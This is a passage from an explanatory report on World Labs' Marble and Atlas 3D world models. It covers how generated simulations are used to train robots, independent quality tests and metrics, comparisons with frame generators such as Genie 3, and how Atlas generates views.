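| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real + 50 from the copy | 33% | 35% |
| 50 real + 50 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real + 50 with varied rooms | 53% | 38% |
| 50 real + 50 with varied objects | 40% | 45% |
| 50 real + 50 with varied rooms and objects | 55% | 48% |

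The full method outperformed training on 100 real recordings by 18 percentage points in new rooms and 13 with new objects, while using half as much real recording. It also outperformed two earlier splat-based systems, GSWorld (38% and 33%) and DISCOVERSE (40% and 35%), although the researchers had to rebuild both for their own robot and tasks.

Each average covers only 60 attempts, so 55% against 37% means 33 successes against 22. Across both columns, the full method succeeded in 62 of 120 attempts, compared with 43 of 120 for the all-real data. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 75 times, so the improvement is probably real.

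The comparison with domain randomisation, which roboticists have used for years to vary lighting and textures at random, is much closer. The policy trained this way succeeded in 53 of 120 trials, and two equally good policies would differ by at least nine successes about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore supports adding varied simulation to real recordings, but it doesn't establish that Marble's elaborate variations are better than randomly changing one room's lighting and textures.

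Marble made the varied rooms, while the varied objects came from the library. In the table, varied rooms alone raised success in new rooms to 53% but hardly helped with new objects. A plain copy of the room did not improve success in new rooms, so the benefit came from variety rather than photorealism. The experiment did not test hand-built rooms or rooms from another generator, and Lu and colleagues write that a different model, such as HY-World 2.0, could replace Marble.

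More simulated data helped further. *From Seeing to Simulating*, an earlier version of the paper by Lu, Shen and colleagues, added up to 1,000 cousin recordings to 50 real ones for the tableware task. With both the room and the objects new, success on the real robot rose from 10% to 85%. That would be 2 and 17 successes out of 20, too big a difference to be due to chance. But they didn't test 1,000 recordings from a single copied room, or 1,000 with random lighting, so part of the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. The newer version extends this test to all three tasks and finds an upward trend in each.

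In tests run entirely in the simulator, adding cousin recordings helped more with new objects than in new rooms. Adding 200 of them to 100 originals raised average success over seven tasks from 66% to 71% in new rooms and from 46% to 63% with new objects. The pattern was the same for π0, a large vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its success rate rose from 78% to 83% in new rooms and from 55% to 76% with new objects. In both cases, the added recordings also tripled the amount of training data.

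*SimFoundry* (2026) does not use Marble, but its results support the general idea of training robots in generated simulations. The system, whose project page is hosted by NVIDIA, builds simulations from video. Training with varied objects improved average success on real robots by 17%, training with varied scenes by 21%, and training with varied tasks by 40%.

### World Labs' real-to-sim-to-real results

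World Labs acquired its own robotics team on 21 July 2026, when it announced that the company SceniX was joining it (World Labs, 2026). SceniX had been working on real-to-sim-to-real, which means copying a real place into a simulator, training or testing a robot there, and returning the robot to the real place. World Labs published the first results a week later and credited them to the SceniX team. A week is too short to build such a system, so SceniX must have developed most of it before joining.

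SceniX filled Marble's largest gap, which is how objects behave when a robot touches them. The post refers only to environments "generated by world models" combined with robot simulation and doesn't name Marble, so readers can't tell how much, if at all, Marble contributed to the results.

The method starts from a physical task, such as packing a box. The team records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. Weight, friction and shape are often uncertain, and cables and packaging bend in complicated ways, so the system uses different modelling techniques depending on what matters for the task. World Labs doesn't describe those techniques.

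To check a simulation, the team plays the same sequence of movements on the real robot and the simulated one, without letting either react to what happens. This open-loop test is a demanding check on the physics because the robot can't correct small errors as it moves. If a simulated cable is too stiff, for example, it will end up in the wrong place. World Labs shows matching videos for packing a box, plugging in a cable, inserting an elastic cable, routing a power cord and passing a cube from one arm to the other, but it doesn't report how far the objects' positions differed.

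Once the simulation matches, the team varies the objects, clutter, lighting, camera position and physical properties, and trains policies in the results. World Labs then ran the policies on real robots. A two-armed ALOHA robot packed boxes, also under changed lighting, and robots worked for one hour without human intervention on each of the following tasks:

- an RB-Y1 robot routed a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms;
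- a YAM robot slid, routed, plugged and unplugged cables;
- a Flexiv robot moved test tubes into tight-fitting places;
- an xArm robot picked single markers out of a pile;
- an xArm robot did the same with pencils in dense clutter.

Deformable cables are hard to simulate, so this range is impressive. But World Labs doesn't report how many attempts each hour contained or whether the team filmed other hours that went worse. If the Flexiv robot moved one test tube a minute, a perfect hour would be 60 successes in a row. A robot that fails on 5% of tubes would still have a perfect hour about once in every 20 hours.

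World Labs writes that the policies used "zero real-world training data". This is true in a narrow sense, but the team used real recordings, including demonstrations of the task, to build the simulations. At the end of the post, World Labs instead describes the real-world training data as "minimal". It also claims that direct transfer from simulation to real robots, across diverse robots and tasks, had happened "for the first time". *SimFoundry*, published a month earlier, had already reported policies that went from simulation to real tasks without further training, including tasks with two arms and with moving parts.

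### Does success in simulation predict success on hardware?

In one experiment, World Labs had an ALOHA robot pass a cube from one arm to the other. The team compared policies of different designs at different checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Each checkpoint got 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones. The cube started inside the area the policy had trained on in half of each set, and outside it in the other half.

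World Labs reports, in charts rather than a table, that policies with higher success rates in simulation also had higher success rates on the real robot, inside and outside the training area. Success rates in simulation also tracked the policies' real-world improvement during training, and successes and failures occurred in similar parts of the tabletop in both settings. In one pair of videos, the policy grasps the cube close to its edge and nearly drops it, both in simulation and in reality.

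World Labs reasonably argues that success rates in simulation and on hardware don't need to be equal as long as they lead to the same decisions. A team with 20 checkpoints could use simulation to discard the worst 15 and test only the other five on hardware, even if the simulator overstated every success rate by 10 percentage points.

The number of real attempts limits how precisely the simulator can be checked. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points after 50 real attempts, compared with 1.6 points after 1,000 simulated ones. Two checkpoints with true rates of 60% and 70% would tie or come out in the wrong order on the real robot about one time in six. The experiment can confirm that the simulator separates good policies from bad ones, but not that it can pick the better of two similar ones. It also covers only one task, which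 uses a rigid cube, and a rigid cube is easier to simulate than a flexible object such as a cable.

Lu and colleagues ran a similar check on their Marble scenes, with four policies at four levels of difficulty. The success rates in simulation and reality had a Pearson correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Some of this correlation is easy to achieve, because almost any simulator will show that new objects make a task harder. More usefully, the simulated success rates were close to the real ones. *SimFoundry* reported a similar average correlation, 0.911, over seven tasks and five policy designs.

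*Research & Insights*, World Labs' index of posts, lists no further post devoted to robotics up to the release of Atlas on 12 November 2026.

### Atlas's robotics demonstrations

When World Labs introduced Atlas in September 2026, it showed two large spaces that the model had rebuilt from phone video, using only 24 frames for each. World Labs then sent different kinds of simulated robots along different paths, and Atlas generated the colour and depth images that the robots' onboard cameras would have recorded. Scanning such places normally takes expensive equipment, so using phone video instead would save a lot of money.

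The demonstrations leave out measurements that a robotics team would want. World Labs doesn't compare the two rebuilt spaces with their real dimensions, or the generated depth images with those from a real sensor on the same path. No robot was trained on the images and then tested in the real building. With 24 frames for a large space, Atlas must have filled in some areas that the camera never saw. If it generated a passage where there is actually a wall, a robot could plan a route through that wall.

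World Labs measured Atlas's accuracy on standard sets of images, where its 3D points had an average error of about 2.5%. An error of that size would misplace a wall 4 metres away by about 10 centimetres. Accuracy may be better or worse in the two demonstration spaces, because the standard sets include the exact position of each camera.

For manipulation, World Labs writes that Atlas "aids in building a simulation" from a few casual recordings, and that rigid, jointed and soft objects move and interact in the simulation. Users can then change the objects, lighting, background and robot movements. The wording suggests that other software does part of the work, presumably including the physics, but the post doesn't explain which parts Atlas does. It gives no success rates for manipulation either.

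### When a scene looks right but is physically wrong

The robotics newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* described Marble as "a weightless world", in which visitors float around and through things. It argued that World Labs would need physics to reach the real world. How much the lack of physics matters depends on what the robot touches. A robot's policy for handling a greasy pan, for example, can fail even when the geometry is perfect.

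A robot that only moves around a house needs a simulation with walls, doorways and furniture in roughly the right places. The simulation doesn't need to include the weight of a chair, because the robot should touch only the floor. The review *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) cites navigation policies trained in splat simulators that worked in the real world without further training. *Habitat-GS* found that agents trained in splat scenes coped better with unfamiliar kinds of scenes. The simulator can import Marble worlds, but its navigation experiments used 120 other splat scenes, mostly from an existing dataset. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the usefulness of splat scenes than for the quality of Marble's geometry.

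Lu and colleagues tested navigation in Marble rooms. They joined several rooms into a house, using the known height of the camera to set the scale, and placed five objects in it. A robot starting in a distant room found the right object in 68 of 100 simulated attempts. Its success weighted by path length was 0.55. This score is the average ratio of the shortest route to the robot's route, with failed attempts counted as zero. In successful attempts, the shortest route was therefore on average about 81% as long as the one the robot took.

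Lu and colleagues ran the same navigation program in a real environment and in its Marble copy to test how closely the two matched. The paths stayed within 0.3 metres of each other on average, as measured by dynamic time warping, which ignores differences in speed. That is accurate enough for crossing a living room, but a robot 60 centimetres wide could still get stuck in an 80-centimetre doorway. They compared the paths and the program's internal maps, but not success rates. They also found that the generated geometry can be wrong away from the point where the panorama was taken, so the far corners of a room are the least reliable.

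World Labs' *Splat Raycasting for Robot Locomotion* describes a simulated walking robot, made by the developer Ruben Fro, that needs no collider. The robot sends out rays and uses the position, size and opacity of the splats they hit to estimate where it can step. It can also climb walls, which suggests that the demonstration is closer to animation than to a test of balance under gravity.

The objection is much stronger for manipulation. A 2-centimetre bump on a worktop hardly shows in a picture, but a cup placed on it will tip over. Lu and colleagues flattened Marble's worktops for this reason. *ReVeal* (2026), a paper on testing robot policies in reconstructed workspaces, warns that reconstruction errors can change how well a VLA policy performs in the simulator, making the test a misleading guide to the real robot's performance. It proposes judging a reconstruction by how closely it matches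 the workspace and by whether policies succeed and fail in it as they do in reality.

However, a policy trained only in Lu and colleagues' corrected copy did about as well on the real robot as one trained on real recordings. Both succeeded 33% of the time in new rooms, and with new objects the rates were 25% and 27%, respectively. Rates this low are more likely to be close to each other. The navigation review also cites work on packing plush toys and routing ropes, in which results from soft-body simulations with splat rendering correlated with real ones. These successes don't refute the objection, because the researchers had replaced or corrected everything the robot touched. In Lu and colleagues' scenes, Marble supplied the background and the initial version of the worktop, while the cup, the microwave door and the cloth came with physical properties from elsewhere.

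Other generators are designed to avoid this repair work by making separate, interactive objects from the start. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) describes EmbodiedGen, in which a language model lists the objects a task needs and how they relate in space, and the system then builds an interactive scene from that list. Training in worlds from its second version raised success on real robots from 21.7% to 75.0%, according to the newsletter *Xiaomi Opens a 38B World Model Built to Generate Robot Data*. Nobody has compared this with Marble on the same robot and tasks, so the figures don't show which approach is better. For a robot that has to open drawers, though, a plain room with working drawers is more useful than a better-looking one whose drawers don't open.

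## Independent tests and comparisons

TechCrunch tried the same prompt in Marble's September 2025 beta and in the version World Labs launched that November, and got the better world from the beta. This is weak evidence about the two versions, because Marble makes random choices each time it generates a world. If both versions were equally good, the beta would still win a single comparison half the time.

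Testers could reduce the role of luck by fixing the seed. Scenario, which sells access to Marble, claims that the same prompt and seed give the same world in Marble 1.0 Draft, 1.1 and 1.1 Plus, only with more detail in the better models. It tried one picture of a science-fiction hangar across versions. Such consistency would be unusual, since different models normally produce different results from the same seed. It could be true if all three versions share the model that makes the panorama, but World Labs doesn't promise it.

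### What users noticed in launch week

A discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew more than 80 comments in the days after the launch. The commenters had either tried the model, which World Labs later renamed Marble 1.0, or only watched the company's demonstrations.

One user found that Marble's worlds were by far the best in the area shown in the prompt image. Quality fell quickly outside that area and more than a couple of metres behind the camera. The user still thought the results were much better than ordinary splats made from so few pictures, but pointed out that eight images, while plenty for a chair, are very few for a home.

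UploadVR's trial with one photograph had a similar result. In Meta's *WorldGen* paper, researchers gave Marble a single view of a village, and the quality dropped once the camera had moved about 3 to 5 metres. World Labs acknowledges this weakness, so it is the best-supported criticism of the launch version.

Other users complained about the meshes. One found that the mesh in World Labs' own example of a room was much worse than the splats, with crude books on the shelves and holes in a blanket by the fireplace. A game developer asked for foreground and background objects as separate files, so that a game engine could handle them individually. That request was still unmet in October 2026, when the survey *Physical AI* (2026) described Marble's mesh as a single static surface.

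A few trials like these can prove that a fault exists, but they can't show how common it is. Suppose a fault spoils 45% of a model's worlds. About one in 20 reviewers who each made five worlds would still get five good ones, and might recommend the model without reservation. Commenters also choose which worlds to write about, and people with strong reactions are more likely to comment.

### Four papers that judge Marble's worlds

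Researchers have more control over their tests, but most of those who have tested Marble had their own system to promote. Besides Meta, they include Tencent, which compared Marble with its own generator in *HY-World 2.0* (2026), and the makers of *ABot-3DWorld 0*, who are building a generator for a map app. *WorldAct* is slightly different because it tests a tool that splits existing worlds into separate objects, not a rival generator.

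| Paper | Marble version | Test scenes | Judges | Scores for Marble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *WorldGen*, November 2025 | Not named | One village | Meta's researchers | None |
| *HY-World 2.0*, April 2026 | 1.0, as of 30 March 2026 | The same panoramas and single images for both systems | Tencent's researchers | None |
| *WorldAct*, May 2026 | Not named | Six indoor scenes | 20 people and GPT-5.5 | Yes |
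| *ABot-3DWorld 0*, July 2026 | Not named | Indoor, street, scenic and aerial scenes | The system's own researchers | None |

Meta's test favoured its own system, WorldGen, which works from the layout of the whole village. Meta gave Marble only one picture from the centre, so Marble had to fill in whatever the picture didn't show. Several pictures or a Chisel layout would have been a fairer input, though Marble may not have accepted them yet when Meta ran the test.

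Tencent's comparison has a better design. In one half, both systems started from the same panorama, so any difference had to come from the step that turns a panorama into 3D. In the other half, both started from the same ordinary picture. Tencent's researchers found that Marble usually strayed from the input, even in areas the panorama or picture clearly showed. When the viewpoint moved far from its starting point, they saw severe blurring and missing geometry in Marble's fences, cars, furniture and arcade machines.

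The paper supports its claim that HY-World 2.0 outperforms Marble only with side-by-side pictures that Tencent selected. It scores its panorama generator and other components against many systems, but gives no score for Marble. It is also inconsistent about the size of the advantage. The main text says HY-World 2.0 outperforms Marble on detail, while the caption under the pictures made from ordinary images claims only "comparable quality and superior completeness".

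ABot-3DWorld 0 used the same procedure as Tencent and ran both Marble and HY-World 2.0 with default settings. The paper reports blind spots, local blur and distorted geometry in both. Its harshest criticism is that Marble, when given several photographs or a video, "seems to discard the original geometric and photometric evidence" and invents more than it should. The paper illustrates this with five photographs of one scene.

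This criticism is plausible because Marble apparently turns sets of images and videos into a panorama first, which could easily lose the depth cues that come from photographing a room from several places. The loss would matter most to people who want a copy of a real room. The same paper concedes that Marble "dominates indoor scenes", but finds its coverage of cities limited. The praise for indoor scenes is stronger evidence than the criticism, since the researchers had nothing to gain from it.

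### Why quality falls away from the starting point

Tencent has published how its generator works, which World Labs hasn't done for Marble. On Nvidia's H20 chips, HY-World 2.0 makes a world in five stages:

1. It generates a panorama (15 seconds).
2. It plans camera paths through the scene (182 seconds).
3. It generates new pictures along those paths (286 seconds).
4. It estimates depth from the pictures and lines everything up in 3D (102 seconds).
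5. It fits splats to the result (127 seconds).

Tencent also tried leaving out some of the camera paths. Splats fitted to the panorama alone had massive holes. Adding ordinary paths through the scene removed most of the large faults, but the sides and backs of a car, a cabin and an arcade machine stayed incomplete until the camera also circled them.

If Marble works in a similar way, the users' complaint has a simple explanation. The model has little to go on wherever it has generated few pictures, and the fault gets worse with distance from the starting point. More pictures would help, but they take time. HY-World 2.0 needs 712 seconds per world, compared with about five minutes for Marble by World Labs' estimate. (The two times come from different hardware, so they don't show which method is more efficient.)

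### Ratings from 20 people

Of the four papers, only WorldAct includes human ratings of Marble. Twenty people rated pictures of six Marble scenes, including kitchens, restrooms and storage rooms, and of objects cut out of those scenes. They gave each picture 1 to 5 points on four criteria, without knowing whether it showed the original or the converted version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated 50 matched pairs of scenes and 50 of objects on the same criteria.

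| Average rating out of 5 | Whole scenes, people | Whole scenes, GPT-5.5 | Single objects, people | Single objects, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 4.41 | 3.04 | 2.49 | 1.78 |
| Complete surfaces | 4.44 | 3.62 | 2.58 | 2.24 |
| Clean edges | 4.28 | 2.90 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Naturalness | 4.20 | 3.06 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

People clearly liked the rooms. They liked the objects much less, but Marble doesn't offer those objects as products. WorldAct's software had to cut them out of the splats, which may have caused some of the damage, and a jar that stood against a wall had no back to begin with. The researchers also had a reason to welcome low scores for these objects, because their tool replaces them with new ones, which scored 3.75 overall.

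The score of 4.41 is hard to interpret because nobody rated another generator's rooms in the same study. The raters saw pictures rather than walking around the rooms, so they may have missed the blurry areas that bothered users on Hacker News. Still, ratings from 20 people across six scenes are better evidence than a page of hand-picked comparisons.

### What agreement with the prompt measures

Papers in this field often use automatic scores because ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect. To measure agreement with a prompt, researchers commonly use CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture or a text into a long list of numbers. It gives similar lists to pictures and texts that belong together. If a is the list for the picture and b the list for the prompt, the score is

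similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Two pictures can also get a score this way, which shows how closely a generated view matches the picture that the user supplied.

A single score for a whole image can hide errors in its parts. *Look Before You Edit* (2026), a paper on editing splat scenes, reports that CLIP can reward an edit that spreads a colour across the entire image. Someone who asks for a green dinosaur could get a green room and a high score. CLIP may also be unreliable for judging layout, which Pyae's participants struggled with. A room with three tables might score as well as one with the single table the user asked for.

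Comparing new views with the user's picture might also reward repetition. If the picture shows kitchen cupboards, the wall behind the camera could reasonably have a door and a bookcase, but a generator that repeats the cupboards on every wall might score higher. ABot-3DWorld 0 beat HY-World 2.0 by 0.917 to 0.911 on this measure, a difference too small to settle much on its own.

### What consistency between views measures

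A world should also look like the same place from different positions. *Lyra 2.0* (2026) tests this by generating a video of a scene, fitting splats to it, and comparing renders of the splats with the original frames. The comparison uses LPIPS, a neural measure of how different two pictures look. If the video shows the same window in two different places, no single 3D scene can reproduce all the frames, so the measured difference increases.

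This test can give a dull video a high score. The ABot-3DWorld 0 paper reports the same problem with a related measure, which follows each pixel from one frame to another and back, and checks whether it returns to where it started. A model in training could score well by hardly moving the camera, so the researchers added a second score that kept the video close to what the model had produced before.

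The consistency test is almost too easy for Marble, because its splats don't change. Even a badly generated area, such as a grey smear behind a sofa, would look consistent from all sides.

### How far automatic scores match people's judgements

Tencent's researchers relied on a user study to choose between versions of one component, because the usual automatic scores didn't match what people saw. The version with the highest score for visual quality, 4.237, received 60.61% of users' votes on quality. Tencent chose another version, which scored 4.205 but received 64.39% of the votes. It did not run a similar user study against Marble.

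WorldAct shows the same problem in Marble's own scenes. After its tool replaced the objects, the scenes' score on MANIQA, an automatic measure of picture quality, rose from 0.334 to 0.362, but people's overall rating of the scenes fell from 4.41 to 4.13.

*PreferenceScene* (2026), a study of generated interiors, compared automatic scores with people's ratings across 24 scenes. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the scenes in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For realism, the tau between automatic scores and people's ratings was only 0.17. Ignoring ties, the two agreed on which of two scenes was better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two random halves of the human raters had a tau of 0.53, or about 77% agreement. Automatic scores matched people's ratings more closely on functionality (0.33) and following instructions (0.36).

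People are the better judges of appearance, but a preference score depends on which systems are compared. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) counts a win as 1 point, a tie as half a point and a loss as 0. In its test of four systems, the frame generator Gamma-World scored 46%. One of its three opponents was a real game engine, which won nearly every time, so Gamma-World would presumably have scored higher without it. A preference score based on appearance also would not reveal that a room is 5% too large.

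### Marble and frame generators

None of the four papers compares Marble with a frame generator, so this comparison is based mostly on what each system is built to do. The table compares Marble with Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and World Labs' own RTFM, a research preview from October 2025.

| | Marble | RTFM | Genie 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence | Fixed 3D file | Looks up earlier frames | Learned, without a stored 3D scene |
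| Interaction | Moving the camera; other software has to add the rest | Moving the camera | Moving around and changing the scene by prompt |
| Moving objects | None in the 3D file | Not a stated feature | Yes |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited, according to World Labs | Several minutes |
| Computing | About five minutes per world, then the viewer's own device | One H100 chip during use | Google's servers during use |
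| Export | Splats, meshes and video | No 3D file | No 3D file |

Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second at 720p, according to artificialimpact's newsletter article *World models*. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that a user can ask for a tap-dancing dinosaur and watch it walk into the scene. DeepMind has also had SIMA, an AI agent that acts in virtual worlds, pursue goals inside Genie 3.

Genie's makers describe it in Google's *Ask a Techspert* as a prototype that early testers use to explore game ideas. But Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, has already built a production simulation tool on Genie 3. A car in a simulator needs other traffic to react to it, which a static world can't provide.

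RTFM seems closer to Marble in purpose, since it lets users look around a scene made from a single picture. World Labs promises that the model never forgets the world, however long users explore. A month earlier, it had advertised Marble's beta in similar terms, as having "no time limits, no morphing, no inconsistency". Marble's worlds stay the same automatically because they are stored as files, but testing the claim for RTFM would require someone to leave a room, walk for an hour and come back.

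MultiWorldBench contains a shorter test of this kind, though without RTFM or Genie 3. In one case, the view left a building and later returned to it. The game engine scored 100 out of 100 for keeping the building the same. Gamma-World and two versions of another frame generator, Solaris, all scored 0 because they removed, changed or replaced it. A Marble world should do as well as the engine, since it also draws the building from stored data. This is only one case, and the best frame generators may well do better than Gamma-World and Solaris.

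Frame generators also cost more to run. The company behind Odyssey 2 needs one Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000, for each person using the model through its programming interface, Fortune (2026) reported. A thousand simultaneous users would therefore require up to $40 million worth of chips, whereas exploring a finished Marble world requires none of them.

This difference should shrink as chips and models improve. DIAMOND, an open-source frame generator trained on a shooting game, already runs on a desktop graphics card. But according to the same Hacker News discussion, it produces only 10 frames a second at 160 by 160 pixels, about 1/86 as many pixels per second as Genie 3.

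### Other ways to make 3D files

Marble's most direct competitors also produce files. HY-World 2.0 returns splats, a mesh, a point cloud and a panorama, much like Marble, and Tencent has released it openly, so a laboratory can run it on its own computers. In a test on ten scenes, Tencent cut the average number of splats from 5.3 million to 1.4 million with hardly any loss of measured picture quality. SpAItial's Echo-3 is another such competitor, but none of the four papers includes a test of it.

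According to its own researchers, ABot-3DWorld 0 is stronger on streets, landmarks and aerial views. When the input shows a real place, it ties the world to that place on the map. This could be more useful than a better-looking room to someone who wants to preview a restaurant before booking.

Another approach is to have an AI agent assemble a scene from separate objects. *Physical AI* reports that one recent system fills a room with about 71 objects, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier ones, and that 95.6% of them stay in place when a physics engine is turned on. OpenAI promotes 3D world and object generation as a main ability of GPT-6 Astra. In the Agentic RSR project, an agent running this model turned a video of a robot's workspace into a simulation with joints and solid surfaces. It then wrote programs for 18 robot tasks. Ten worked in simulation, and eight of those also worked on real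 robots.

These agents threaten Marble most where users need working objects, but Marble probably remains better at photorealism. A studio could use both, placing furniture made by an agent in a room generated by Marble.

### Explicit 3D or learned frames?

The argument for frame generators draws on AI's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with enough data and computing power tend to overtake methods built around human ideas about a problem. Vincent Sitzmann, who works on computer vision at MIT, expects 3D methods to be overtaken in this way. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes him as writing that world models "skirt all conventional intermediate representations" and directly solve a much more general problem.

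Sitzmann was writing about computer vision research, where people still adapt models to single tasks such as tracking points or reconstructing a scene in 3D, and he wasn't discussing Marble. But splats and meshes are also intermediate representations, so if he is right, having a model represent a room as two million coloured blobs is an unnecessary step.

Genie 3's consistency, which emerged in training, is the best evidence for this view. Frame generators can also learn what happens next, which a static file leaves out. According to *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (animajumdar, 2026), video models dominated work on world models for robots in early 2026. In one method, the model generates a video of the robot succeeding at a task, and a second program works out which movements would produce that video.

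*Valerant* (2026) builds game maps by exploring a scene with a model that generates frames in response to actions. In a comparison with HY-World 2.0, users preferred Valerant 83% of the time. The paper attributes this to HY-World's panorama, because errors in it can grow when the system fills in the missing regions. Marble also starts from a panorama, so it could have the same problem. However, Valerant's makers ran the test themselves, and they had to convert HY-World's separate pictures into a form that they could compare with their own videos.

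Defenders of explicit 3D can point to the faults of video generators. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then turns into a sofa. Better models make such mistakes less often, so this objection may not last. World Labs' *3D as code* makes a more durable argument, that people can inspect and correct a stored scene. *Physical AI* says that a world like Genie's has no explicit state and that people can judge it only by the consequences it predicts. For example, the width of a doorway in such a world may change each time the model draws it.

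The strongest reply to the bitter lesson, though, is that makers of 3D files can benefit from it too. HY-World 2.0, ABot-3DWorld 0 and Lyra 2.0 all generate pictures or video first and then turn them into splats, so better video models should give them better 3D files, which users can still download. But the conversion takes extra work. ABot-3DWorld 0 needs two rounds of repair to produce clean splats because its videos have low effective resolution and are inconsistent with each other in places.

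This reply works for a kitchen but not for a busy street. Once the system turns the video into fixed splats, the cars no longer move, and a file can't contain every way they might have reacted to a new driver. A conventional game engine can supply simple reactions, but somebody has to write the rules. Supporters of learned frames have the better argument here, provided their models learn the right reactions and not just convincing pictures of them.

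Some researchers are trying to combine stored 3D geometry with learned models. Microsoft's *Beyond Pixel Context Windows* (2026) proposes neural simulators with a persistent 3D state, and *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) treats interactive world models as a kind of game engine. World Labs is also moving in this direction with Atlas, which produces both frames and explicit 3D. In such a system, walls could come from stored geometry and smoke from a learned model. The difficult part is handling interactions between them, such as when a car generated by the model hits a stored wall that should break.

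## Atlas, World Labs' next model

Atlas can both store a scene as 3D data, as Marble does, and make each picture from earlier pictures, as World Labs' 2025 frame generator, RTFM, does. World Labs introduced Atlas on 1 September 2026 and opened it to everyone on 12 November, exactly a year after Marble's launch. In a Hacker News discussion that johnsutor (2026) started on the day of the announcement, a World Labs co-founder placed Atlas between a renderer and a simulator because it draws views of a scene but can also output geometry.

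### How Atlas generates a view

World Labs describes Atlas as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". Suppose a user has one photograph of a living room and wants to see the sofa from the window:

1. Atlas takes in the photograph together with its camera pose. It also accepts text and depth maps, and treats a video as a series of images. This makes it multimodal.
2. The photograph goes into a spatial context, a collection in which every image and depth map has a position and direction in the same 3D space.
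3. The user specifies the pose for the new view, by the window and facing the sofa.
4. Atlas starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains, which is diffusion. The transformer, the type of network behind language models, relates the new picture to everything in the context.
5. The new picture becomes part of the context for the next one. This makes the model autoregressive.

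If the photograph doesn't show the back of the sofa, Atlas makes it up in step 4. Later views should then show the same back, because the generated picture is now in the context. A mistake in an early picture can carry over into later ones in the same way.

The noise removal follows a method called rectified flow. During training, the software mixes a clean picture x with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

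At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to estimate ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise, so that it can later move the opposite way, from noise to a picture. For a single brightness value with x = 0.8, ε = −0.4 and t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the direction is −1.2. Subtracting t times the direction, 0.5 × (−1.2), from 0.2 recovers the original 0.8.

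With a real picture, the first estimate is closer to a blurry average of everything the back of the sofa could look like. The model therefore takes several small steps and makes a new estimate after each. More steps take longer but generally give a better picture. (Atlas works on a compressed version of the picture, which saves computing.)

Users can control the view exactly by entering the camera pose as numbers. Genie 3 takes keyboard commands instead, as the co-founder pointed out on Hacker News, so it has to learn where each key press moves the camera.

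The context can hold only a limited number of images. Atlas's project lead compared this to the limits of language models and suggested choosing which images to include, as RTFM does when it retrieves nearby frames.

Atlas is weaker at motion. It can use footage of an event from three to five phones to freeze a moment and show it from a new angle. It can also generate some movement, such as cars driving through a city, but the co-founder said this could be improved. One Hacker News user noticed dominoes appearing and vanishing in World Labs' demonstration. Another said that a drum set and a vending machine on the website looked like flat layers.

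World Labs hasn't published Atlas's size, and it describes the training data only as a large and diverse multimodal collection. One customer wrote in the discussion that a vendor of 3D models had named World Labs as a client. If this secondhand claim is true, World Labs may have trained Atlas partly on existing 3D models.

### More photos, less invention

World Labs demonstrated how extra photographs affect Atlas's output. It gave Atlas one ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas reproduced the garden and invented everything around it. When World Labs added a photograph of the cottage next to the garden, Atlas got both right but still invented the house to the left. World Labs then added a photograph of that house and reported that the whole scene was accurate.

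Atlas generated World Labs' flights over Stanford's Main Quad from 2 to 25 ground-level pictures. Aerial views like these probably aren't "accurate" in every part, since photographs taken from the ground rarely show the far side of a roof. Atlas had to invent more of the campus when it had fewer pictures.

World Labs says that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and that Atlas can use more than a hundred. But the co-founder explained that photographs of a real place must overlap, with the same object appearing in more than one, so that software can work out where each camera stood. If someone photographs only the kitchen and the bedroom, the software cannot connect the two rooms.

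Users can also place unrelated pictures in the 3D space by hand and have Atlas generate a connection between them, such as a hallway or a doorway. World Labs made its one-minute demonstration video this way from seven unrelated images, using a hand-designed camera path.

Atlas has a mode that adds no invented content and only estimates the depth of each pixel in the supplied images. Everything hidden or out of view stays empty. This would suit the crime scenes in *Final Twist* better than a Marble world, because it would leave a gap where Marble might invent a doorway that someone could mistake for a real one.

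The new design also addresses the complaint in the ABot-3DWorld 0 paper that Marble seems to discard geometric evidence from sets of photographs, because Atlas keeps the individual images and their positions. Atlas should therefore do better on the five photographs in that paper, but nobody has published that test.

### From pictures to splats

Atlas can generate a depth map along with each new picture. Together, the depth map and the camera pose give every pixel a position in 3D space. If a camera 1.6 metres above the floor looks straight ahead, and the pixel at the centre has a depth of 3 metres, that pixel becomes a point 3 metres in front of the camera and 1.6 metres above the floor. Another picture of the same spot should give the same position.

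Together, the pictures produce a point cloud, a large set of coloured points with gaps between them. Atlas fills the gaps and converts the cloud into Gaussian splats, the format Marble uses. World Labs doesn't say whether a network predicts the splats directly or the software fits them to the pictures by trial and error.

### The camera test

World Labs tested how well Atlas and five video models follow a camera path. Each trial used one input image and one to three camera movements, such as turning or moving sideways. Outside raters then judged which of two videos followed the path better. SiliconANGLE described the evaluation as blind.

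The raters preferred Atlas to every rival. It received 75% of the votes against MiniMax H3, 81% against Gemini Omni Flash, 86% against Happy Horse 1.1, 93% against FLUX 3 and 94% against Seedance 2.5. World Labs says Atlas's advantage grew as the paths became more complicated.

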